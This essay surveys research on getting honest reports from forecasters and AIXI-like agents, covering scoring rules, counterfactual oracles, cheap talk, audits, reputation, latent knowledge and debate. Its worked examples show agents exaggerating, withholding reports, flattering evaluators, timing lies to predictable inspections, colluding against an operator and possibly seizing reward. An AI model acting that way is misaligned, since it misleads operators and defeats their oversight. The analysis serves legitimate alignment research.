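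Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a model that covers the petrol case, in which the true probability moves towards the forecast. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, some report close to the honest one has a higher expected score, unless the undisturbed probability is 0, one half or 1. In Chan's simulations, experts overstate probabilities above one half and understate those below it.

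Chan also considers audits. If an expert pays an expected penalty of $c$ times the squared distance from the undisturbed probability, which is 0.6 in the petrol case, the best report becomes $0.6 + 0.05/c$ as long as that is below 1. With $c = 1$, it is 0.65. The exaggeration shrinks as the penalty grows but never disappears. Combining the same penalty with a fixed salary removes the exaggeration, since the expert then gains nothing from a predictable event. But the auditor would already need a good estimate of the true probability, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose audit penalties on an algorithm.

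Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. For each such rule and each possible fixed point short of certainty, they construct a case where that fixed point is the only one and some other report scores better. They also show that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth responses, then with probability 1, no report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both honest and optimal.

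The best report can be further from honest when forecasts influence the world more strongly. For two outcomes and the Brier score, their bound implies that the reported probability differs from the probability that results from the report by at most half the strength of the influence. In the petrol case the strength is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual difference is 0.2.

With two outcomes, they get a stronger result. If the operator knows an upper limit on the influence, some proper scoring rule brings the best report as close to honest as the operator likes. They use rules whose payments grow exponentially with the reported probability. With an influence of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, accuracy matters about 360 times as much for reports near two thirds as for reports near one half. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few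 cents in another, and they prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. This wouldn't affect AIXI, which maximises expected reward at any scale, but a system that learns from limited data might become less accurate where the stakes are low.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the influence. A newspaper that asks whether there will be no shortage, a brief one or a long one therefore can't eliminate the error by choosing a better scoring rule.

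Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, randomly generating how the forecast influenced the outcome. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. In these toy worlds, the outcome depends linearly on the forecast, so the numbers give only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

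Even an honest forecast may do harm. In their example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because depositors react to each one in a way that makes it accurate. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run much less likely.

Another approach is to change how the agent optimises. A learner could treat the probability that resulted from its last forecast as fixed and report it next time. In the petrol case, a learner that starts at 0.9 would then report 0.75, 0.675 and 0.6375, approaching the honest 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. AIXI doesn't work this way, because once it has learned that its reports affect the outcome, it takes the effect of each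 possible report into account.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If the trouble comes from people reading the forecast, the operator could score only forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume a sufficiently clever oracle might find an answer that persuades people to release it, and want to remove any reason to try.

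Each time the oracle answers, there is a small random chance that the answer is hidden from people. If it is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If it isn't, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer. Since the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is hidden, it does best by reporting the probability of the outcome given that nobody sees the answer, a probability that the answer can't change.

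The answers describe a world in which nobody read them, so they can be wrong once people do. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage would be 0.4 without any forecast. The oracle reports 0.4, the newspaper publishes it, and the chance rises to $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The oracle has honestly reported what the chance would have been without a forecast, but 0.4 is wrong as a forecast for the coming weekend.

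Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the companies earned fixed amounts from 0 to 25. When the public saw it, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because a company that usually earned 6 would earn 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6.

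When people want a warning, though, they often need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A town that is told it would flood without sandbags knows to lay them. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only in the model the agent uses for planning, so no real answer has to be thrown away. Applying this to AIXI would require changing its definition, because AIXI uses the same mixture of programs for learning and planning.

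The original design has practical limits too. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. The operator also mustn't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected that, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

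The most important condition for AIXI is the shutdown, because its horizon has to end with the question. If AIXI kept running after people read its answers, it could expect rewards from later questions, and what people did in response to its current answer might affect those rewards.

### Paying one forecaster to beat another

Hiding answers doesn't suit someone who needs forecasts to make a decision. They would ask what will happen under each option and then choose, so the forecasts determine which option they take, and people can check only the forecast for that option.

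*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example from Othman and Sandholm to show how paying a single forecaster for accuracy can reward a false report. A manager can choose project A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or project B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The manager picks the project with the higher reported chance of success and pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score for that project. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the manager picks A and the expected score is $-0.69$. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B, the manager picks B and the expected score rises to $-0.56$, because B's outcome is easier to predict even though B is the worse project. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead the manager to the best option.

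Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Choosing a more predictable project raises everybody's score by the same amount, so the advantage cancels. The manager also follows an optimistic rule, judging each project by its most favourable forecast. If one forecaster again claims that A has a 20% chance while the other honestly reports 50%, the manager still picks A. The liar's expected score is $-0.92$ against the honest forecaster's $-0.69$, so lying lowers its expected payment by 0.22.

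Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing its own reports, the manager takes the best option and all forecasters are honest about it. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all forecasters alike and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The same subtraction would help with the petrol forecast, although Hudson doesn't discuss that kind of case. Let two forecasters report $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let drivers react to the average. The first forecaster's expected Brier loss minus the second's is

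$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_1^2 - p_2^2\right) - 0.6\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

which is smallest at $p_1 = 0.6$, whatever the other one reports. Each forecaster still influences the outcome but no longer profits from making it predictable.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training let the networks learn from the effect of their predictions on the decision. With an ordinary score, they became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy improved on both measures. One version of this score also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and it worked faster than training in which predictions had no influence.

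The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson lists forecasters with different information as an open theoretical problem. Forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about options the manager doesn't take, because nobody scores those forecasts. Hudson describes ways to strengthen this incentive, such as choosing at random among options the manager would accept anyway.

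The theorem describes an equilibrium between forecasters, but if both forecasters are AIXIs, the convergence results don't show that either would learn to predict the other. Each AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable.

### Answers that make later questions easier

Suppose the operator learns the outcome of each question, the report doesn't affect that outcome, and the Brier score determines the reward. AIXI may still misreport if its answer affects which question comes next.

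A hotel owner asks AIXI each evening for the probability that the ballroom concert will sell out, and pays it 1 minus the Brier loss. No ticket buyer sees the forecast. Before tonight's doors open, the owner will book another concert for tomorrow only if tonight's forecast is at least 0.5. AIXI assigns a probability of 0.7 to a sellout tonight, and would assign the same probability for a concert tomorrow.

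If AIXI reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.21 tonight and 0.21 tomorrow, for a total of 0.42. If it reports 0.49, tonight's expected loss rises to about 0.25, but the ballroom is empty tomorrow, so AIXI can predict with certainty that it won't sell out and has no loss that night. An AIXI that considered only tonight's payment would report 0.7, but one that also considers tomorrow's reports 0.49, and the owner loses a good concert.

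Hutter's informed agent had no such option, because its guesses couldn't change the next question.

Economists know of a related problem in markets where experts forecast repeatedly. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) describes an expert who is paid for improving on the current public forecast of a number $x$. On Sunday the expert receives a private clue, which is equally likely to be $x$ plus an unknown error or $x$ minus the same error. The public gets a clue of the same kind on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and everyone learns $x$ on Wednesday. Anyone with two different clues can average them to find $x$ exactly. If the expert reports the Sunday clue truthfully, there is a 50% chance that the public works out $x$ on Monday and leaves the expert nothing to improve. If the expert conceals it, there is a 75% chance that the expert can announce $x$ on Tuesday.

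Ban recommends paying less for later forecasts, so that a forecaster loses more by sacrificing accuracy now for an advantage later. This restores honesty under fairly mild conditions, but not in the example of the two clues, where the errors are perfectly related. In the ballroom, the owner would have to pay at most about a fifth as much for each evening's forecast as for the previous evening's. By the tenth evening, the payment would be less than a millionth of the first, and AIXI would have almost no reason to be accurate.

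Shortening AIXI's horizon to a single reward would also remove the incentive, but only if no other question falls within that horizon. The reward for a forecast about an event a month away arrives in a month, so AIXI has no reason to be accurate unless its horizon is at least that long. If the operator asks other questions during that month, AIXI will choose today's forecast partly for its effect on them.

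## When a listener acts on what the agent says

A scoring rule compares a report with the outcome, but often nobody learns the outcome. The operator acts on the report, and AIXI's reward depends on what he does. AIXI can then gain from a report only by influencing the operator, so it matters how much he believes of what AIXI displays.

### What a listener can believe

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, nobody can verify it and it doesn't commit the sender to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

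Their standard example can be applied to the pump. Let the pump's wear $t$ be a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. AIXI knows $t$ from its sensors, but the operator has to choose a repair budget $a$ without knowing it. His loss is $(a-t)^2$, so he would like the budget to match the wear. AIXI's loss of reward is $(a-t-b)^2$, so it does best when he overspends by $b$, perhaps because its reward depends on the plant's output and ignores the cost of repairs. Let $b$ be 0.05, so that the disagreement is small.

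If the operator believed every number, AIXI would display $t + 0.05$. Once he learned to subtract 0.05, AIXI would do better to add 0.10, and so on. So exact reports can't be both honest and believed. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of $t$ into intervals and in effect reveals only which one $t$ is in.

With $b = 0.05$ there can be at most three intervals. AIXI displays "light" when the wear is below 0.13, "moderate" up to 0.47, and "heavy" above that. The operator sets the budget to the middle of the interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At the first boundary, AIXI would like a budget of 0.18, halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so it gains nothing by switching words. It does better with "light" just below the boundary and with "moderate" just above it.

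Each interval has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it, here 0.2, so that the next budget up is too large for AIXI to gain by exaggerating. Four such intervals would not fit in the range. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, even two don't fit, and the operator ignores whatever AIXI displays.

Coarser equilibria also exist, including one in which the operator always ignores AIXI. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, the finest equilibrium is better for both sides on average, and that the receiver does better in it as their interests become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist.

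In the pump example, the operator's average loss is 0.083 without any information, 0.023 with two intervals and 0.016 with three. AIXI's loss is always 0.0025 higher than his. If he could count on AIXI to display the exact wear, his loss would be zero and AIXI's would be 0.0025, about a seventh of what it loses with three intervals. So AIXI would gain from being reliably honest, but whenever the operator believes it, exaggerating brings more reward than honesty.

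Displaying "heavy" for heavy wear is honest but vague. The model determines how much information the sender conveys but not which words it uses, so AIXI could equally display "light" for heavy wear if the operator had learned the code. In the model, the receiver also understands the sender's interests. If the operator instead took every number at face value and never learned otherwise, AIXI would keep adding 0.05.

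### When both want the same outcome

If $b$ is zero, AIXI has nothing to gain from exaggerating. Researchers study this case as an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn from the person what that is. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the person is the sender. In one example, the person compares risotto recipes that differ in the amount of butter. For each pair, they can name either recipe as better or say that they can't tell the two apart. The honest message is always their best choice, because the robot uses whatever it learns for their benefit.

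That result assumes people choose consistently. Benavoli and colleagues also consider people whose choices contain random errors. Someone who really prefers a new recipe may mistakenly favour the old one today. They can get the old one by making the robot underestimate the new one, so a misleading message is best for them in that round. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best over many rounds but leave the proof to future work.

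The way people are asked can also produce such errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, points out that people who compare a language model's answers usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. They may then pick differently on another day, which looks like irrationality to a system that learns from their choices.

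The same logic holds when AIXI is the sender and shares the operator's interests. If the operator makes the best decision he can with what he knows, telling him more can only help, and AIXI does best to be honest. But if he handles reports badly, AIXI has a reason to mislead him. Suppose a repair costs each of them 2 and a breakdown costs each of them 10. AIXI is 90% sure that the pump will fail without a repair, so waiting has an expected cost of 9 for each. The operator, however, repairs only when he sees a warning of 95% or more. If AIXI displays its honest estimate of 90%, he will wait. AIXI therefore displays 95%, so he repairs the pump and each of them loses only 2.

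Shared interests are also difficult to arrange. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, so that reward would have to track everything the operator cares about, including faults he never notices. If his satisfaction sets the reward and he dislikes bad news, their interests diverge.

### Hiding and withholding

The conflict is sharper when the listener might switch the agent off. Ward and colleagues analyse a game in which an AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. The AI first chooses whether to help humans, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The AI gets $1$ for doing what suits its type and $-1$ otherwise. It gets another $10$ if it stays on and $-10$ if it is shut down.

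If the human shuts down unhelpful AIs, an unaligned AI gets $1 - 10 = -9$ by acting according to its type and $-1 + 10 = 9$ by helping. So both types help, and the human learns nothing from their behaviour. The human gets 1 for each correct decision and $-1$ for each wrong one, so they average 0, but they would get 1 every time if the AI revealed its type. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that a listener does best with a truthful sender, provided the sender affects the listener's payoff only through the listener's decision.

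This equilibrium depends on the odds that an AI is aligned. If more than half of such AIs were unaligned, a human who couldn't tell them apart would do better to shut down even the helpful ones. An aligned AI would then need some proof of its alignment that an unaligned one couldn't copy.

Whether an agent gains from informing people can also depend on what they would do without the information. In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI controls whether an intelligence report about a possible nuclear attack reaches a human commander. The commander wants to launch only if an attack is coming, while the AI gets its reward only if the commander doesn't launch. Suppose the report has a 70% chance of predicting an attack. The commander would always launch without the report but only 70% of the time with it, so the AI passes it on. If the chance is 30%, the commander would never launch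 without the report, so the AI withholds it.

In the second case, the AI makes no false statement and doesn't know what the report contains. Ward and colleagues still count this as deception, because the commander acts differently from how he would if he had seen the report. They acknowledge that a definition based on honesty would exclude this case.

### Audits and fines

An operator who can't trust AIXI's interests can check some of its reports. Return to the two-word version of the pump, and suppose AIXI is certain that the pump is faulty. The operator again pays 1 for "sound" and 0.2 for "faulty", but now he inspects the pump with probability $q$. If he finds that AIXI has displayed "sound" for a faulty pump, AIXI pays a fine of 3 instead of receiving 1. The expected reward for lying is

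$$(1-q)\times 1 + q \times (-3) = 1 - 4q$$

Honesty earns a reward of 0.2, so lying is better for AIXI only if $q$ is below 0.2. The operator can make honesty the better policy by inspecting slightly more than one report in five. If AIXI were only 90% sure of the fault, a lie would sometimes turn out to be true and escape the penalty, so he would have to inspect about 22% of reports. If rewards can't be negative, he can add 3 to each of them without changing AIXI's choice, because AIXI compares only the differences.

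With a fine of $F$, AIXI does better by lying when $q$ is below $0.8/(1+F)$. With a fine of 79, inspecting just over 1% of reports would therefore deter AIXI. AIXI is not risk-averse, so a rare large fine deters it as well as a frequent small one with the same expected loss.

AIXI must also be unable to predict which reports the operator will inspect, so rolling dice to choose them would be safer than following a computer's pseudorandom list. A program that generates the list is among AIXI's hypotheses. After seeing enough inspections, AIXI could predict them and display "faulty" on inspection days and "sound" on the others.

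The fine also deters AIXI only if AIXI expects it. An AIXI that has never lied has never been fined, so it may underestimate the fine and try a lie. If AIXI is always honest, the operator learns nothing new from inspections and may stop paying for them. AIXI would eventually notice, and the fine would no longer deter it from lying.

### Reputation

Losing future business can take the place of a fine. Suppose the operator asks about a faulty pump in every round. Honesty pays 0.2 a round and a lie pays 1, but after each lie there is a chance $q$ that he finds out and never pays AIXI again. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, meaning that a reward one round later counts $\gamma$ times as much. Permanent honesty is then worth $0.2/(1-\gamma)$, and lying until caught is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. Honesty is better when

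$$\gamma > \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,q}$$

If every lie is caught, $\gamma$ has to exceed 0.8. If one lie in ten is caught, it has to exceed about 0.976.

Hutter's formula uses a horizon instead of a discount factor. If there is a fixed last round, AIXI lies in that round because it has no future reward to lose. It starts lying earlier when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 10%, each lie reduces its expected future reward by a tenth, and starting in the sixteenth round before the end, that loss is less than the 0.8 it gains by lying.

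| Chance of catching each lie | Discount factor needed for honesty | Rounds of lying before a fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.976 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.9975 | 161 |

An operator who knew about this could stop asking 16 rounds early, but if AIXI expected that, it would lie in the 16 rounds before he stopped. If AIXI instead always looked the same number of rounds ahead, at least 17, and the chance of detection were 10%, it would always plan to lie later and never do so, much as the agent in Hutter's example never takes its holiday.

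AIXI can gain from telling a lie even if the lie is certain to be caught, provided the reward is large enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, a lifetime of honesty is worth 4, so AIXI would give up its reputation for a single lie worth 5. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* also warns that short-term gains can be too large for reputation to prevent dishonesty.

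Reputation gives AIXI no reason to be honest about questions that nobody can check. With $q = 0$, the formula requires a discount factor above 1, which is impossible if later rewards count for less. A good record on checkable questions may even make the problem worse, because the operator becomes more willing to believe AIXI about the others. So reputation supports honesty only where people are likely to discover lies and AIXI gives enough weight to future rewards.

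### Why AIXI can't bind itself

AIXI would gain from a binding promise in the cheap-talk example, where reliable honesty would cut its loss to one seventh. It would also gain in the castle game if raids did enough damage, since the defender then does better when everyone knows it can't lie.

The paper that contains the castle game illustrates the general problem with an example in which an AGI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it nicely. Both would benefit from the deal. But once Alice has been nice, the AGI gains nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the AGI badly. The paper proposes that the AGI visibly change its own utility function so that breaking its word would lower its utility. This makes sense only if the AGI expects the change to serve its original goals better and others can at least partly observe it.

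AIXI can neither commit itself to honesty nor show others that it has. Its actions can change the environment but not the formula that chooses its next action. If it displays "I will report every fault from now on", that is just another report, and in the next round it will still lie if it expects more reward from lying. Others can't check whether the formula has changed, because in Hutter's framework they can't read AIXI's work tape.

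AIXI can, however, arrange to be punished for lying. It could ask the operator for more inspections, or give control of its rewards to an auditor who withholds them after a false report. AIXI would do this if the operator rewarded reliable reports enough. The arrangement lasts only as long as AIXI can't gain more reward by undoing it, and that condition is doubtful because AIXI might be able to seize control of the reward.

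An agent that could rewrite its goals might hide a mechanism that later restored the old ones. It would also have less to lose from a ruined reputation, because it could break a promise and then win back trust by modifying itself again. People who knew this would rely less on its reputation. The paper also compares being able to bind yourself to being able to cast a spell that forces you to tell the truth. If everybody knows you could cast it before a first date or a trial, you look dishonest if you don't. People couldn't infer dishonesty from AIXI's failure to change its formula, but they could if it refused an audit that required little effort.

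### Several AIXIs talking to each other

When two AIXIs exchange reports, neither has the other among its hypotheses, as with the rival forecasters. Each might still predict the other well in practice, using a computable approximation, but this isn't guaranteed.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of hypotheses that includes the agents using those hypotheses to reason. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it, and answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that choose actions as AIXI does can belong to this class, so each can assign some probability to the truth about the other. They may still fail to learn to act well in an unknown environment. A different type of agent, which picks a hypothesis at random and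 acts on it for a while, does converge to approximate equilibria.

An equilibrium doesn't ensure honesty, since cheap-talk games always have one in which the listener ignores the messages. Suppose one AIXI reports on the pump to another, and both receive the same reward. If the second has learned to ignore the reports, they don't affect the first one's reward, so its tie-breaking rule decides what it displays. The second then has no reason to start paying attention. Both would gain if the first reported honestly and the second listened, but neither can gain by changing alone.

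The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory of AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, so it can cooperate in ways that standard AIXI can't.

The paper doesn't analyse honesty, but the idea could apply to it. Suppose two agents send each other one warning at the same moment, and an honest warning reduces the sender's reward by 0.2 and increases the receiver's by 1. A standard AIXI would be dishonest to avoid losing the 0.2, since its choice can't affect the warning the other agent is sending. But suppose a self-predicting agent thinks that if it is honest, the other agent is 30 percentage points more likely to be honest too. It then expects honesty to gain it 0.3 and lose it 0.2, so it sends an honest warning. The same reasoning could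 lead two such agents to deceive their operator together.

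## Judges that can be fooled and rewards that can be seized

Scoring rules, audits and reputation all require somebody to eventually find out what was true. If nobody can, the operator has to reward the answers that seem right to him, and AIXI will learn to give those.

### Grading without the answer key

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some futures look fine on camera even though something has gone badly wrong, perhaps because somebody has tampered with the camera to hide it. The model may have had to work this out to predict the images, but people who see only the images won't learn it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such a model to report the information it has about events off screen.

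An obvious plan is to ask the model questions, grade its answers and train it on the grades. An honest model would do well, but so would an evaluation simulator, which works out what answer the evaluator would judge correct and gives it.

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 questions and makes predictable mistakes on 10 of them. An honest agent that knows every answer earns 90 points, because the evaluator marks 10 of its correct answers wrong. The simulator earns 100.

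Research on latent knowledge mostly concerns trained models, but for AIXI the result follows directly from the decision rule. Let $J$ be the answer that the evaluator would judge correct, and suppose AIXI receives 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. If the report changes neither the evaluator's opinion nor any later reward, then the expected reward for reporting $y$ is

$$P(J = y \mid h)$$

plus whatever AIXI expects later, which is the same for every report. AIXI's probability that $y$ is true doesn't appear. So AIXI is an evaluation simulator, and it is honest only on questions where it expects the evaluator to agree with it.

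Suppose an operator judges the pump by ear. The pump runs quietly, but the vibration readings make AIXI 90% sure that it is faulty. AIXI is also 95% sure that the operator will think it is sound. Displaying "sound" therefore has an expected reward of 0.95, while displaying "faulty" has an expected reward of 0.05.

If reports can change the evaluator's mind, AIXI can do better than a simulator that takes his opinion as given. Suppose the operator has a 60% chance of deciding that the pump is faulty. Displaying "faulty" then has an expected reward of 0.6. AIXI will instead display "sound" with a list of reassuring, accurate temperature readings if that would make him 80% likely to decide that the pump is sound.

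### When rewarding the truth is enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a circle for each fact about the environment, a square for each decision and a diamond for what the training rewards. Arrows between circles show which facts influence which others. An arrow from a circle to a square means the agent knows that fact when it makes that decision.

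The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences these measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to them, but nobody measures sunshine itself. The developers can base rewards only on what they observe, so no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward. They can grade answers about sunshine only against their own guess.

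A fact can be latent for someone who has all the data. A drone's operator might see every point in its laser scans without knowing what shape they form, while the drone's software recognises a wall. Developers can sometimes make latent facts observable, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he pointed a telescope at the place where astronomers had calculated Neptune must be. Friedl and colleagues doubt that this will ever work for everything people want to know.

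Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it names the agent's best guess, so the agent doesn't have to report a probability. In their example, a football referee follows linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he occasionally makes an honest mistake. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He is honest too, although he had all the information he needed to be right.

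An infallible video review would lead either referee to make the call he thinks most likely to be right, even if his beliefs are mistaken. Any reward for correct answers would have the same effect.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that an agent's honest answers will be true under certain conditions. The agent's observations must settle the question, meaning that a correct model of the world would give the true answer a probability of 1. The proof then uses Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent that performs almost optimally under every change to its environment must have learned an almost correct causal model. If the agent's expected reward is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, its probabilities are wrong by at most a constant times $\delta$. Once that error is below one half, the agent gives the true answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is right.

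Greater capability can't help the referee whose linesmen err 1% of the time, because his observations don't determine the answer. AIXI doesn't automatically meet the performance condition either, because a badly chosen prior can keep it from acting well.

### Predictable mistakes and random ones

Most evaluators are not infallible. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake, in the terms of Friedl and colleagues, when the agent's observations make one answer the most probable truth and a different answer the most probable verdict. They prove, as Theorem 5.1, that if this happens anywhere in training, every agent that performs optimally there is dishonest. The proof is short. The agent gets its reward for matching the verdict, so an optimal agent must give the most probable verdict, and on at least one question it believes something else. ("Dishonest" here doesn't mean that it always lies. In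 the example with 100 questions, the simulator answers 90 of them honestly.)

Random mistakes do less harm because the agent can't aim at them. Suppose AIXI gives probability $q$ to the pump being faulty, and the evaluator reaches the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the state of the pump. The expected reward for "faulty" exceeds the expected reward for "sound" by

$$(2q-1)(1-2\varepsilon)$$

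This has the same sign as $2q-1$ as long as the evaluator is right more than half the time. With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.82 and 0.18, so AIXI still displays "faulty". The noise weakens the incentive but doesn't reverse it. If the ten mistakes in 100 had been random, the honest agent would still have earned about 90, but no other agent could have expected to earn more.

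Asymmetric errors can change which verdict AIXI displays, though. Suppose the evaluator misses one fault in five but never sees a fault that isn't there, and AIXI is 60% sure of a fault. The chance that he finds one is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, which is less than half, so AIXI displays "sound". Random errors also distort probability reports, even with a proper scoring rule. If the operator scores AIXI's probability against a verdict that is wrong 10% of the time, AIXI reports 0.82 when it believes 0.9.

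Whether a mistake is random also depends on who is predicting it. If an evaluator gets careless late in the afternoon, the mistakes look random to an agent that ignores the time of day. AIXI would learn the pattern if any program of moderate length captured it, so it would find more mistakes to exploit than a weaker agent could.

### Perfect grading in training

Developers might respond by grading only questions they are sure of. Friedl and colleagues consider an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake in training. Afterwards, people use the trained agent on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. An agent that learned to predict whether code is correct and an agent that learned to predict the engineer's label would give identical answers throughout training and differ only on the subtle faults, where the developers most need an honest answer.

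Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. If the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes in some other situation, and training does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in it, then training may produce the evaluation simulator.

The theorem doesn't give a probability for this outcome. Indifference is also a strong condition. Rewards can't distinguish the two agents, but a learning algorithm might still favour one, perhaps because it is easier to represent. According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, but this is true only if the strategy has no such bias, or none that developers can count on.

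AIXI's goal is fixed, so training can't give it the wrong one, but AIXI faces a similar ambiguity about its environment. If the evaluator has graded every answer correctly so far, the evidence fits both programs in which reward follows the truth and programs in which reward follows the evaluator's verdict. Suppose AIXI assigns probability 0.7 to reward following the truth. On the first question where it expects the evaluator to be wrong, it answers honestly. The evaluator marks the answer wrong, which eliminates the programs that predicted a reward for it, and AIXI starts to answer as the evaluator would.

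Friedl and colleagues compare their problem with auction design. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but the auctioneer then has to hand the object over. Someone who wants to elicit latent knowledge hopes for an agent that stays honest when honesty isn't rewarded. AIXI can't become such an agent, because its incentive to be honest is only ever instrumental.

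Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which fails for AIXI if its surviving programs contain nothing that corresponds to a cellar. Theorem 5.1 leaves out persuasion, because it assumes that the answer affects only the reward. The evaluator is assumed to have a correct model of the world and to err only because he lacks information, which Friedl and colleagues themselves call overly optimistic. They consider only questions about the value of a variable, and they don't offer a solution.

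Friedl and colleagues cite *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception* (Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt, 2023) for the point that an agent may deceive people in pursuit of its goals. An evaluation simulator can be dishonest without deceiving anyone in that sense. If the operator already believes, wrongly, that the pump is sound and AIXI displays "sound", AIXI has failed to correct a false belief but hasn't created one.

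### Paying a second system to object

An evaluator who can't find the flaw in an answer could reward someone else for finding it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum game in which two agents argue in front of a human judge. Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

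In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know how to assess the last point, which neither side can answer, rather than everything about both places.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

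They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. If a single agent proposes a solution, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect debaters argue for enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

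Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{20}$, which is about a million, and how many of those are in the lower half. If her total is false, she must be wrong about at least one half. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who could never have counted the primes himself, checks whether that number is prime.

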